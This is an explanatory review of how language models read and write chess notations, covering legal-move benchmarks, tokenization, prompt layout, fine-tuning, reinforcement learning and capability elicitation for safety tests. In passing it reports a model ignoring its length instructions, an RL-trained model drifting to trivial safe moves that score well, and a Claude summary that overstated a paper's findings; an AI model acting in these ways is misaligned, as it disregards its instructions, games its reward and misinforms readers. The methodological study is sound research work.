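- Random-placement positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces a side scattered over the board.

The table shows how often each model suggested a legal move. The GPT figures are for moves in coordinate notation and the other two rows for moves in algebraic notation.

| Model | Common | Random moves | Random placement |
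|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 37.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (2025) | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning (2025) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning (2025) | 99.8% | 91.8% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning (2026) | 97.8% | 83.0% | 28.0% |

Every model did worse at each step away from familiar positions, except GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, which did worse only at the last step. Because these differences are so large, a notation test has to use the same positions in both notations.

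Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence that models fail to apply the rules in unfamiliar positions, because the rules are the same in every position. However, the sets also differ in how often the player to move was in check, which was 54% of the random-placement positions and 0.4% of the common ones. A player in check must deal with it immediately, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. With moderate reasoning, 21.9% of GPT-5's moves were illegal in random-placement positions with check, compared with 0.9% in those without. Nearly all its remaining failures therefore came from overlooking a check or answering it wrongly, not from a general inability to read strange positions.

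Being in check doesn't explain all of the weaker models' illegal moves. In positions without check, GPT-4o still made illegal moves 51.7% of the time when pieces were placed at random and 32.7% of the time after random moves.

Claude Opus 4.6's last figure has a different problem: many of its answers were cut off. Pleiss and colleagues limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, which is plenty for a move and a short explanation. But in 200 of the 500 random-placement positions, it reasoned at length, against its instructions, and reached the limit. Excluding those answers lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72.0% to 54.3%. The remaining answers may come from easier positions, so neither figure reliably measures how well it knows the rules.

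In the same study, each model gave its move in both coordinate and algebraic notation, which comes close to the comparison of answer notations that chess benchmarks lack. Over all 1,500 positions, GPT-4o's moves were illegal 36.7% of the time in coordinate notation and 41.5% in algebraic. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the figures were 29.7% and 33.8%. GPT-3.5 did worse in coordinate notation, with 80.3% illegal moves against 74.7% in algebraic. The two newer models did slightly better in coordinate notation, which is probably rarer in their training data.

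The comparison is somewhat biased against algebraic notation. The prompt asked for the coordinate move first, so the algebraic one may be a faulty translation of a legal move. The scoring software also rejected ambiguous algebraic moves, such as Nd2 when either knight could go there. Asking for the algebraic move first in half the prompts would show how much the order matters.

Even a model trained only on chess can play worse in unfamiliar positions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a 270-million-parameter network that takes FEN strings as input. It plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops towards amateur level in Chess960. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect strategic ideas in the network's internal activity. A classifier trained on standard positions recognized a strong knight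 outpost 83.6% of the time in standard chess and 72.4% in Chess960.

Lomasov and colleagues take this drop as a sign of memorization. But a classifier trained on Chess960 positions did no better on them, at 72.5%, so the idea may be harder to detect in Chess960. The classifier may also have had too few examples, since there were only 40 Chess960 positions for each idea.

### Finding the legal moves

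A model might play illegal moves because it has lost track of where the pieces are. One way to investigate is to give it a list of the legal moves, so that it only has to choose one.

*LLM Chess* normally lets a model request this list, but one experiment removed that option. The models played 30 games in each condition against an opponent that moved at random, and a draw counted as half a win. Without the list, Grok 3 Mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, scored 36.7% instead of 63.3%, a drop equivalent to eight wins. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 86.7% instead of 95.0%, a drop equivalent to two and a half wins, which could easily be chance. Both models were using little reasoning.

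The main text of *LLM Chess* reports the opposite result for o4-mini, an improvement from 73.3% to 86.7% without the list. This comparison is misleading because the board format also changed. The standard version showed models a board drawn with Unicode chess symbols, while the version without the list used a FEN string. With both FEN and the list, o4-mini scored 95.0%, so the improvement came with the change of format, and removing the list probably made the model slightly worse.

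Even the corrected comparison doesn't show that the models had lost track of the game. In *LLM Chess*, a model can request the current position on every turn, so it doesn't have to remember or reconstruct it. The list instead removes the need to work out which moves are legal. It also shows how to write each move in coordinate notation, which could help a model that can choose a move but can't write it correctly.

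Lists of legal moves seem to matter in training too. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that two small open models needed the list to learn anything meaningful about chess, and that the choice between algebraic and coordinate notation made little difference.

The blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) reports a much larger gain, with a list of legal moves raising Claude Opus from 8% legal moves to 73%. The figure appears in a summary written by another model, Claude Sonnet 5. The summary is about ChessBench, a benchmark separate from ChessBench LLM, but the only sources it lists are ChessBench's pages on coherence, ratings and accuracy. It doesn't give the version of Opus or the number of positions. In the same conversation, by its own account, Claude had given a wrong reference for another paper and overstated that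 paper's findings.

The figure also fits badly with other results. On ChessBench LLM, which supplies the position and the moves so far, versions of Claude Opus released between 2024 and 2026 choose a legal move at the first attempt 85% to 99% of the time. A rate of 8% might still be right for an unusually hard set-up, but it isn't usable evidence until someone traces it to an experiment. A longer version of the summary, *ChessBench* (2026), also concedes that the result wouldn't show whether the model lacks a lasting representation of the board or only struggles to work out the legal moves.

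A better test of whether a model loses track of the position would give it the same game twice, once as a move list and once with the current position added. If adding the position helps, the model was having trouble reconstructing it. If the model still plays illegal moves, it has trouble reading the position or applying the rules.

### Tokens and length

A change of notation can also cause errors before the model reasons about the chess itself, because it changes the tokens the model receives. A tokenizer might keep a common string such as Nf3 in one or two tokens but split N-KB3 into N, a hyphen, KB and 3. The model then has to combine more tokens, some of which it knows mainly from other contexts, such as KB, which usually means kilobytes outside chess.

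Each Unicode chess symbol takes three bytes in UTF-8, and a tokenizer without a token for the whole symbol may split it into those bytes. In *LLM Chess*, o4-mini scored 73.3% with a board drawn in Unicode symbols, 88.3% with one drawn in ordinary letters and 95.0% with FEN, and this splitting might be part of the reason. But the FEN string also contains castling rights, which the drawn boards omit, and Grok 3 Mini scored between 61.7% and 63.3% with all three. So tokenization may explain little of the difference in o4-mini's scores, or it may affect some models much more than others.

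Unfamiliar chess positions can produce unfamiliar tokens even when the notation stays the same. Pleiss and colleagues point out that tokenizers may split the FEN strings of common positions into large, familiar chunks but those of random positions into single characters. They argue that a model with a robust grasp of the rules should cope with this. That may be a reasonable standard, but it doesn't establish how much of the decline comes from the tokens, and they didn't test other ways of writing the positions.

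*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that varied the notation of a move and also measured its tokens. It studied how models react when a transcript of Othello, Connect Four or Sokoban contains a failed move followed by an error message. Gumaan wrote each move as a short code, a full phrase or a number. In Othello, for example, d3, "place a disc on column d, row 3" and 19 all mean the same move, where 19 is the square's number counting from zero.

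The main experiment used eight small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters each. On average, recording a failed move in the transcript made the model more likely to repeat it, multiplying the probability of each token in the move by about four. Nearly all of this increase came from the presence of the move itself, and the error message made almost no difference. The models were unlikely to choose most of these moves themselves. When a model was already likely to make a mistake, recording it usually made the model less likely to repeat it.

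If models copy a string of tokens, the way a move is written should matter, and it did. In the base version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, the effect per token was almost four times as strong for short codes as for full phrases. But a phrase has more tokens, so its total effect could be just as large. Across five versions of the model, moves with more tokens showed a stronger effect per token once Gumaan controlled for notation type.

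In another result, failed moves that shared more tokens with a legal move seemed less prone to copying, but they were more prone to it after Gumaan controlled for the model's initial probability of choosing each move. A new notation can change a move's length, its overlap with other moves and its initial probability together, so comparing two notations doesn't show which of these caused a difference in results. The experiment measured copying in small models, and larger models solving a problem may respond differently.

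### Layout and scoring

Small changes to a prompt's layout can affect a model's score even when the question stays the same. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, which rewrites a prompt in many equivalent layouts and measures the gap between the worst and best scores. One layout might put "Passage:" and "Answer:" on separate lines, while another might capitalize them or leave out the colons. With the open model LLaMA-2-13B, the gap reached 76 percentage points.

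None of these changes affects the notation of the task. If a tester uses one prompt for algebraic notation and another for descriptive notation, the gap in scores could come entirely from the difference in layout. But the range between the best and worst of many layouts tends to grow as the tester tries more of them, and a typical pair would differ by less.

*Flaw or Artifact?*, a 2025 reply to this line of research, attributes much of the reported variation to scoring. It tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Some common scoring methods compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed options instead of letting it answer freely. Others look for an exact string and reject correct answers that are worded differently. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, the differences between templates shrank substantially and the ranking of the models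 became more stable.

The two findings are compatible, because both the models and the scoring methods had changed since 2023. For current models, the reply gives good reason to look at wrong answers before blaming the prompt. But a lenient judge would be a poor choice for some notation tests. If the correct answer is B-QN5 and the model writes B-N5, the judge might infer the intended move and mark it correct, even though the ambiguity is the error the test is meant to catch. The judge may also be bad at descriptive notation.

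It is safer to record two scores, one for choosing a legal move and another for writing it correctly. Of the errors counted in *LLM Chess*, 62% were replies in which the software couldn't find a valid action, and 38% were illegal moves. A single failure rate would make many models look worse at chess than they are, because much of their trouble was in following the required reply format.

### When the answer is too long to write out

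The best-known dispute over answer formats began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles but failed completely at around ten disks. The paper treats this collapse as a limit on their reasoning.

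The models had to write out every move, which critics considered an unfair test. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, and they wrote it successfully. Lawsen also pointed out that the models had failed some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles because those puzzles had no solution. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but the criticism of the river-crossing puzzles was correct.

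The length of the answer explains only part of the collapse. If each move takes about ten tokens, a solution for ten disks needs around 10,000 tokens, well within Apple's limit of 64,000. A solution for 13 disks needs over 80,000 and doesn't fit. The token limit alone can therefore explain failures on the largest puzzles but probably not those at ten disks, unless the model had already used most of its tokens on reasoning.

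Small errors could account for more of the failures. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution has 1,023 moves, and a model that gets each one right 99.9% of the time will complete all of them without a mistake only about 36% of the time. By most standards such a model understands the puzzle well, yet its score would fall steeply as the puzzles grew.

Asking for a program removes this problem but creates another, because a model can write the standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi from memory. The solution is a few lines long and appears in many programming textbooks. A program shows that the model knows or can find a method, but a full list is needed to show that it can carry the method out. Apple's researchers had also tested this distinction by giving the models the method in the prompt, and performance collapsed at about the same point.

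*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested whether long answers alone explained models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi by letting them solve the puzzle in shorter stages. The models still had difficulty at around eight disks, so answer length wasn't the only obstacle. However, they solved solvable river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travelers. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the disk counts are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Answer length still matters when testing notation, because a re-encoding that makes every move longer uses up the token limit sooner and gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

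### Controls for a notation test

A tester could apply these lessons to descriptive notation by extending the test suggested earlier, in which a model continues database games cut off after ten moves. Every condition would use the same games, and the prompt would vary as follows.

| Game given in | Answer in | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic | Algebraic | The starting point for the other rows |
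| Descriptive | Algebraic | Reading the notation |
| Algebraic | Descriptive | Writing the notation |
| Descriptive, plus the current position in FEN | Algebraic | Whether the model had lost track of the pieces |
| Algebraic with the file letters reversed | The same reversed notation | An unfamiliar convention with ordinary tokens |

In the last row, reversing the file letters turns a into h, b into g and so on. The Ruy Lopez, 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, becomes 1. d4 d5 2. Nc3 Nf6 3. Bg5. Every move is still a normal string of the same length, so awkward tokens can't explain a lower score.

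This version could still confuse a model, because the new moves are also those of another real opening, the Richter-Veresov Attack. A model that ignored the reversal might even get the right answer by luck, since Black's usual reply in the Ruy Lopez, a6, becomes h6, which is also legal in the Richter-Veresov. The tester should therefore include questions to which the two readings give different answers, such as the square of White's king, which is d1 with the reversal and e1 without it.

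Each condition should use several layouts and repeat some questions unchanged. If the score varies by five points between layouts of the same game in algebraic notation, a five-point gap between algebraic and descriptive notation isn't evidence that the notation made a difference. The instructions should explain the notation equally fully in every condition, with the same number of examples. They should also ask for only one answer at a time, so that a model can't find its move in one notation and translate it into another.

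Before running the models, the tester should have a chess program translate every game and answer into the new notation and back. This would catch ambiguous entries like the ones in Winter's old books. The program should also accept every legal move, so that models aren't penalized for choosing a legal move other than the expected one.

The token limit has to be high enough for the longest notation, and the tester should count unfinished answers separately from illegal moves and unreadable replies. Reporting how many tokens each condition used also helps, because conditions with equal scores can differ in the amount of reasoning, as they did with o1-preview's ciphers.

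## Attempts to remove the failure by prompting and training

Trying to fix the failure can also help show why a model fails in an unfamiliar notation. If adding a few words to the prompt is enough, the model probably already had the skill and the notation only made it hard to use. But a model that needs millions of training games may have learned the skill from them.

Even a small repair can mislead if, like a list of legal moves, it does part of the task for the model.

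### Repeating the game before moving

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested a range of language models at chess, and most played terribly. The exception was GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model built to complete text. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) summarizes a follow-up in which Dynomight blamed much of the problem on the chat format.

Two changes to the prompt helped GPT-4o most. One was to include three examples, each a game record with a valid next move. The other, which Dynomight called "regurgitation", was to have the model repeat the whole game before adding its own move. Given 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, for example, the model would answer 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 instead of just Nc6. After a lot of experimenting with prompts, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

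Three examples can't teach a model to play chess, and repeating the game adds no information, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the skill. According to Willison's summary, repetition helps the model reconstruct the position. It may also help by turning the reply into a game record, the kind of text from which the model learned to predict moves. A tester could separate these explanations by having the model repeat the game in coordinate notation, which would still take it through the moves in order but wouldn't look like an ordinary game file.

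Users had tried a similar method in 2023. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a "magic prompt", learned from a friend, that gave the model the full game record before each of its moves and asked only for the next move. Its author thought ChatGPT then played about as well as a decent club player would blindfolded. This prompt puts the record in the user's message, whereas Dynomight's puts it in the model's reply.

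The chat format seems to be a better explanation for OpenAI's models than for others. *Rauno's Shortform* reports that Dynomight found a much smaller gap between text-completion and chat models from other developers. But a commenter pointed out that Dynomight had given the text-completion models instructions, as if they were chat models. They might have played better with only a game record to continue.

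Dynomight also reportedly found that a list of legal moves made models play worse. This is surprising because the small models in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* learned nothing meaningful without such a list. One possible reason is that a long list interrupts the game record that a model would otherwise continue.

### Automatic searches for better prompts

Software can now search for helpful prompts. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six search methods on eight models. It used 1,118 puzzles from Lichess, half for the search and half for the final test. Each prompt contained the position in FEN, a list of the legal moves and an instruction to find the best move. The search methods could rewrite the instruction, add solved examples or both.

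Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one method. The largest gain was 7.6 percentage points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which went from solving 26.3% of puzzles to 33.9%. Examples made up about 78% of the text of its best prompts. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, because the study made more than 40 comparisons without correcting for their number.

Examples could also lower a model's score. One method that only added examples took GPT-5.6 Luna from 31.7% to 23.2%, and no method raised its score. The prompt that helped Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. If a prompt that worked on one model fails on another, a tester therefore can't conclude that the second model lacks the skill.

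These modest gains don't rule out more hidden chess skill in recent models, because the searches varied only the instructions and examples. The position always came as a FEN string without the moves that led to it, so no search could have found Dynomight's trick of repeating those moves. Most of the models also ran with little or no reasoning.

### Translating into the familiar notation first

A more direct remedy is to have the model translate the problem into familiar notation, solve it and translate the answer back. This worked for disguised planning problems. DeepSeek-R1 planned well after Obadinma and Zhu rewrote the problems using the meanings the model had worked out itself.

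Descriptive chess notation is a harder case. Take the game 1. P-Q4 N-KB3 2. P-QB4 P-K3 3. N-QB3 B-N5, which is 1. d4 Nf6 2. c4 e6 3. Nc3 Bb4 in algebraic notation. To translate B-N5, a model has to work out that Black's pawn move to e6 opened a path for the bishop on f8, while the bishop on c8 is still blocked by pawns, and then count five ranks from Black's side. A model that can't follow a game in descriptive notation therefore can't reliably translate it either.

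Mistakes also accumulate, so a model with 98% accuracy per entry would translate all 20 entries of a ten-move game correctly only about 67% of the time. However, a wrong entry often makes a later move impossible, so a model that checks its work may detect the error and go back.

Models sometimes switch to a familiar notation without being told to. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) asked two openly available models, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, to explain chess moves in coordinate notation. Many of the explanations used algebraic notation anyway, and one that discussed the move g7g6 described a capture as "b3xa4", a mixture of the two. This shows that models can move between notations while they explain a position. Reasoning models have more opportunity to do this before they answer, which may partly explain why o1-preview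 did so much better than GPT-4 with rare ciphers.

A model that can run code can also try translating the notation with a program. GPT-4o wrote Python functions that applied a cipher perfectly, even though it made mistakes when applying the cipher itself. For descriptive notation, a model could write a program that lists the legal moves at each turn and picks the one that fits the entry. In the game above, for example, only one legal bishop move fits B-N5. But a model with code tools might also be able to run a chess engine, so a tester has to decide which tools to allow before treating the score as a measure of the model's own chess ability.

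To find out whether translation is the obstacle, a tester could ask the same questions in the original descriptive notation, in the model's own translation and in a program's translation. If only the program's translation restores the score, the model can play but can't translate. If neither translation helps, something other than translation is causing the failure.

### Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on chess

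Fine-tuning is a larger intervention because it changes the model itself. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a forum post from a training program for AI safety researchers in the winter of 2023–24, reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 did not remove the difference in performance between two ways of presenting the same game, even though the model got to practice with each.

The researchers compared two main layouts, one of which also had a version in plain English.

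| Layout | How the model receives 1. e4 e5 2. Nc3 |
|---|---|
| One block | All the moves in a single message, after an instruction to act as a chess tutor |
| Move by move | Each move in its own message, alternating between the user and the model |
| Move by move in English | The same, but with "pawn to e4", "pawn to e5" and "knight to c3" |

The test positions came from about 6,000 games between people on Lichess, 500 between versions of Stockfish and 300 played by GPT-3.5 models. Each game was cut off at a random point, and the prompt asked for the next move. Before any fine-tuning, the best prompt produced illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst a little over 25%. These figures exclude prompts that often produced replies that weren't chess moves.

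The model made more illegal moves, and worse legal ones, with the move-by-move layouts. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Repeating the task at the end of the user's message helped a great deal, but adding sample answers hurt badly. One of those samples, aRxd3#, should be Raxd3# in algebraic notation, so the prompt may have taught the model a mistake. Telling the model that it was playing White made little difference overall, even though this was false for half the positions.

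The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately on each prompt using best-of-N, a method that collects several answers to each question and trains the model on the best one. This largely removed the differences between the one-block prompts. The five models trained on those prompts often chose the same moves, perhaps because they had learned the same way of playing.

The gap between the one-block and move-by-move layouts remained after fine-tuning. The models fell into two clear groups, and the move-by-move group made more illegal moves. Those models also agreed with the fine-tuned one-block models less often than GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning had when given one-block prompts. The researchers concluded that training on the move-by-move layout had failed to bring out the same chess skill.

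Presenting the game move by move seems to have mattered more than renaming the moves. The ordinary move-by-move layout used the same algebraic notation as the one-block layout, so the notation can't explain most of this difference. The plain-English version, which did change the notation, fell into the same group as the other move-by-move prompts. But nobody tested English moves in a single block, so the effect of the English alone is unknown.

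Even the best fine-tuned model made more illegal moves than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had no fine-tuning on the task and played illegally in about 0.1% of positions as White and 0.25% as Black. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct received an unfinished game in PGN, with a header, and continued it. The researchers suggest that either the chat format or the training for chat had damaged the chat model's play. With the best prompts, however, the chat model's legal moves were about as good as those of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. That comparison used only positions where no version had played illegally, which were probably the easier ones.

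Results from one model don't support a claim as broad as the post's title. A commenter proposed naming GPT-3.5's chess in the title instead, and suggested that more training might have closed the gap. GPT-3.5 had probably seen an enormous number of games in one format, so chess may be an extreme case. The training method could also matter. Best-of-N uses answers that the model can already give, so it may teach less than a large collection of strong players' games would.

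### A missing check sign

A much smaller change of notation caused a larger failure in one model, though fine-tuning could mostly repair it. Algebraic chess notation usually marks a check with a plus sign, as in Bb5+. The sign is redundant because anyone who knows the position can see that the king is under attack, so deleting it from a game record is a very simple re-encoding.

Yusuf's *Checking out models* describes an experiment on ChessGPT, a small model that Adam Karvonen trained on 16 million games in PGN. A team deleted the plus sign that marks check and tested how often the model chose a legal move when its king was in check. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 games without plus signs. They also tried deleting the x that marks a capture, as in Nxe5. The table shows the percentage of legal moves.

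| Sign tested | Model | With the sign | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| + (check) | Original | 99.3% | 57.6% |
| + (check) | Fine-tuned without + | 97.9% | 92.2% |
| x (capture) | Original | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| x (capture) | Fine-tuned without x | about 49% | about 45% |

Fine-tuning reduced the gap for the check sign from 41.7 percentage points to 5.7, using less than 0.1% as many games as the original training. Yusuf concludes that the original model detected check only when the sign was present, and that fine-tuning forced it to detect check from the positions of the pieces.

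Another of the team's results suggests a different explanation. They gave the original model 1,000 moves that delivered checkmate and tested whether it would end them with #, the sign for mate. When the earlier signs were missing, it was right 72.9% of the time, and nearly all its mistakes were plus signs, the sign for check. It could therefore tell that a move attacked the king when it had to write the sign itself. It may only have needed to learn to use that knowledge when choosing the reply, which would explain why a little training helped so much.

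The results for captures are harder to interpret. The original model depended less on the x, yet fine-tuning without it ruined the model's play even when the x was present. Training on games with randomly placed plus signs had a similar effect, and afterwards only about half of the model's moves were legal. Yusuf suggests that removing the x disrupts the structure of a move more than removing a final plus sign does, but also that the training set-up may have been unsuitable.

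### Reinforcement learning in two notations

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) used this method to train two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. For each position, the model wrote eight answers, and a separate chess network scored the move in each answer by its estimated chance of winning.

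The paper's appendix reports that both models learned well when they read and wrote moves in algebraic notation, but did substantially worse with coordinate notation. The researchers suspect that the models had seen much more algebraic notation in their original training data. The main text mentions only that coordinate notation brought no measurable improvement, which could give readers the impression that the choice of notation made little difference.

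That may be right, but the two notations also gave the models different amounts of help. The prompt listed every legal move, and in algebraic notation the list marks captures, checks and checkmates. In one example, White can checkmate with the queen, and the list includes Qg7#. In coordinate notation the same move is g6g7, which doesn't show that it is checkmate. A smaller model in the same study chose Qg7# after writing that Black's king was in the center, when it was actually in the corner. The model could have found the move by looking for the # sign.

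Many puzzles end in checkmate or depend on a check, so these signs could help a model a lot. Removing them from the algebraic list would show how much of the advantage came from familiarity.

The format of the position mattered much less. The models did about equally well with a FEN string, the moves so far or both. They may not have read any of these closely. When the researchers gave the untrained models a FEN string and up to five moves and asked for the new position, none ever got it right. Even after training, the best models solved only 25% to 30% of the puzzles, which the researchers attribute to a lack of chess knowledge that reinforcement learning couldn't supply.

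Qwen2.5-7B did learn with coordinate notation when its training began differently. Dionisopoulos and colleagues started with the instruction-tuned version, which made legal moves 8% of the time. They trained it on a chess engine's best moves in coordinate notation, along with other chess data, and the rate of legal moves rose to 60%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 90%, without a list of legal moves. They chose coordinate notation because algebraic notation has complications that could cause avoidable errors. They didn't train the model in algebraic notation, so their result doesn't show which notation works better.

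In the same study, reinforcement learning with one set of training data raised the share of legal chess moves from 34% to 82%, but the average quality of those moves fell. The share of moves that the researchers classed as trivial rose from 4% to 55%, so the model had apparently learned to play safe moves instead of good ones.

### Changing how the board is written

A tester can also make the input easier to read. Dionisopoulos and colleagues looked at three versions of a chess position: ordinary FEN, FEN with spaces between the characters, and a board drawn in letters and dots. Each has tokenization problems. Qwen's tokenizer merges some neighboring pieces in FEN, such as PPP, into one token. Spaces prevent this, but a space and a digit then take two tokens, while a space and a letter take one. On the drawn board, the last square of a row shares a token with the line break only if that square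 is empty.

The untrained model scored about the same with all three formats. This is weak evidence that the format is unimportant, because the model made legal moves only 8% of the time and had little room to do worse. Dionisopoulos and colleagues chose the drawn board after reading the model's answers, and found the problem with line breaks only late in training.

Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, trained two language models, Llama and Pythia, to choose chess moves from FEN strings. Neither model learned the task successfully with its normal tokenizer. They then made every character its own token and wrote out the empty squares one by one, so that a rank such as `1B2p3` became something like `.B..p...`. Both models then trained without trouble. Because the two changes were made together, it isn't clear how much each one helped.

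Once trained, the Llama model chose the move Stockfish ranked best about 58% of the time, compared with 40% for a model trained on game records. Its estimated rating was 2630, about 500 points above the other model's. Junkin and Nathanson's explanation is that only the model trained on game records has to reconstruct the board from a list of moves first.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The models differed in size and earlier training, and the game records came from matches between chess engines, while the positions came from another dataset. The prompts with FEN strings also listed the legal moves. A model the same size as the one trained on game records did even better with FEN, at over 60%, but it could process the whole string at once instead of from left to right. Each result comes from a single training run.

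Still, these results make it unlikely that FEN is inherently hard for language models. In 2023, ChatGPT did better with move lists than with boards, probably because it had seen many more of them. With enough training on positions, a model can do better with boards instead. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned a language model on positions in FEN, and it reached a rating of 1788. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* reports that this took about 20 billion tokens of chess data and warns that so much FEN can damage a model's ordinary writing. The result shows that a model can learn to play from FEN, but it is little evidence of what the model could do before that training.

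### Reading the board through a chess engine

In October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen at Princeton went further and replaced the written board in their language model, QUEEN (*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*).

QUEEN connects a language model to Leela, a chess engine's neural network that reads the FEN string and plays at a nearly superhuman level by itself. The language model gets the position from Leela's internal activity, which it can use while it writes. It also gets a new token for each of the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, because its normal tokenizer splits square names inconsistently.

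To teach the language model to read this unusual input, Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connections on questions about where the pieces stand, which moves are legal and what the board would look like after several more moves. They then trained the model on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations of good moves, and afterwards tested what happened without each part.

| Version | Rating | Puzzles with no mistake on the first move |
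|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Written board instead of Leela | 514 | 9.7% |
| Leela, but no training on the questions | 514 | 1.3% |

The written board contained the same information as a FEN string, and the model that used it had the same training on the questions, but it still played very badly. (Another model in the study received a rating of 514 for losing all 32 of its games.) The version that received Leela's activity without learning to interpret it did even worse on the puzzles, so a rich description of the position didn't help when the model couldn't understand its form.

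Seven further rounds of training raised QUEEN's rating to 2697, close to the median for grandmasters on Lichess. Much of this strength must come from the Leela engine, because the internal activity QUEEN receives from it reflects threats and promising moves as well as the position of the pieces. The rating therefore doesn't show that the original language model had a hidden ability to play chess well. Still, QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela, and it chose a different move in 54% of positions with several good options.

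### What a low score means for capability tests

Developers and outside testers often want to know the most a model could do, for example to judge whether someone could use it to cause harm. Getting a model to perform at its best is called capability elicitation. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* describes a common approach, in which testers choose a sensible prompt format, fine-tune the model on good examples, measure the result, and conclude that nobody else could do much better without spending much more.

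That conclusion depends on other formats giving similar results after fine-tuning, and for GPT-3.5's chess they didn't. A tester who used only the move-by-move layout would have underestimated the model, even after training it. A score in one format is only a lower bound on what a model can do.

A tester can guess which format will work best for chess because game files are so common. The post contrasts chess with the research organization METR's tests of whether a model could copy itself and adapt to new conditions without human help. Those tasks have no standard notation, so a tester can't easily tell whether a poor result reflects the model's ability or the way the task was written.

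Testers can reduce the risk by trying several formats before they fine-tune, including some that resemble text the model has probably seen. They should use one set of questions to choose the best format and report its score on another, since the highest of many scores is partly luck. If a program can translate the task into a familiar notation, they should test that version too.

The weight a low score deserves also depends on the purpose of the test. A company that plans to use a model with coordinate notation needs to know how well it does in that notation, regardless of what it could do in another. A safety test needs to establish how little effort and money someone else would need to get a better result. Adding three examples to a prompt takes almost no effort, and fine-tuning a small model on 10,000 games costs little, so if either could bring out a skill, the model should be counted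 as already having it.

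## What is represented inside the model

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on different chess layouts produced two clusters of players, as if the model had a separate skill for each layout. But GPT-4o improved greatly when given a few examples and a repeated game record, as if it had one skill that the usual prompt didn't bring out. Scores alone can't easily show which description is right, so researchers also examine a model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes between reading a token and predicting the next one.

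Three hypotheses cover most of the possibilities:

- A shared core with a weak translator: the model converts every notation into the same internal board and chooses its move from that. It fails in an unfamiliar notation because it converts it badly.
- Separate routines: the model has learned to play from each notation independently.
- Local heuristics: the model has no general procedure in any notation, only a large collection of narrow rules that each apply when a particular pattern appears.

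A model with a shared core answers a question *q* by computing *w*(*h*(*r*(*q*))), where *r* reads the notation, *h* solves the problem and *w* writes the answer. Only *r* and *w* depend on the notation. A model with separate routines computes *s*(*q*), with a different *s* for each notation. Junkin and Nathanson suggested that their PGN-trained model has to reconstruct the board first, but they didn't check whether the model represents the board internally.

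The hypotheses make different predictions about a notation that the model has never seen.

| Hypothesis | Performance in the new notation | Effect of a key or a little practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core | Poor, as long as the model can't read or write the notation | Large, because the skill itself is already there |
| Separate routines | Close to zero | Small, and practice in one notation doesn't help in others |
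| Local heuristics | Uneven, depending on which familiar patterns survive | Uneven, with some errors disappearing and others remaining |

### Asking a model where the pieces are

Toshniwal and colleagues used prompts that ended in a move's starting square, such as f1, to look for an internal board. They chose coordinate notation because it allows such prompts.

After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, the bishop on f1 can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A model that completes f1 with g2 has probably failed to represent the pawn there. One that completes it with g1 may have failed to represent the piece as a bishop, since bishops don't move sideways.

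These prompts test where a piece can move. To test where pieces currently stand, Toshniwal and colleagues trained more models on games with piece letters inserted before some of the moves. A prompt could then end in N, for knight, and the correct answers in this position would be the knights' squares, f3 and b1. After training on 200,000 games, the model gave a correct square 100% of the time when the letter matched the kind of piece that moved next in the real game, and 99.6% of the time for other kinds. With 15,000 games, the figures were 91.3% and 89.3%.

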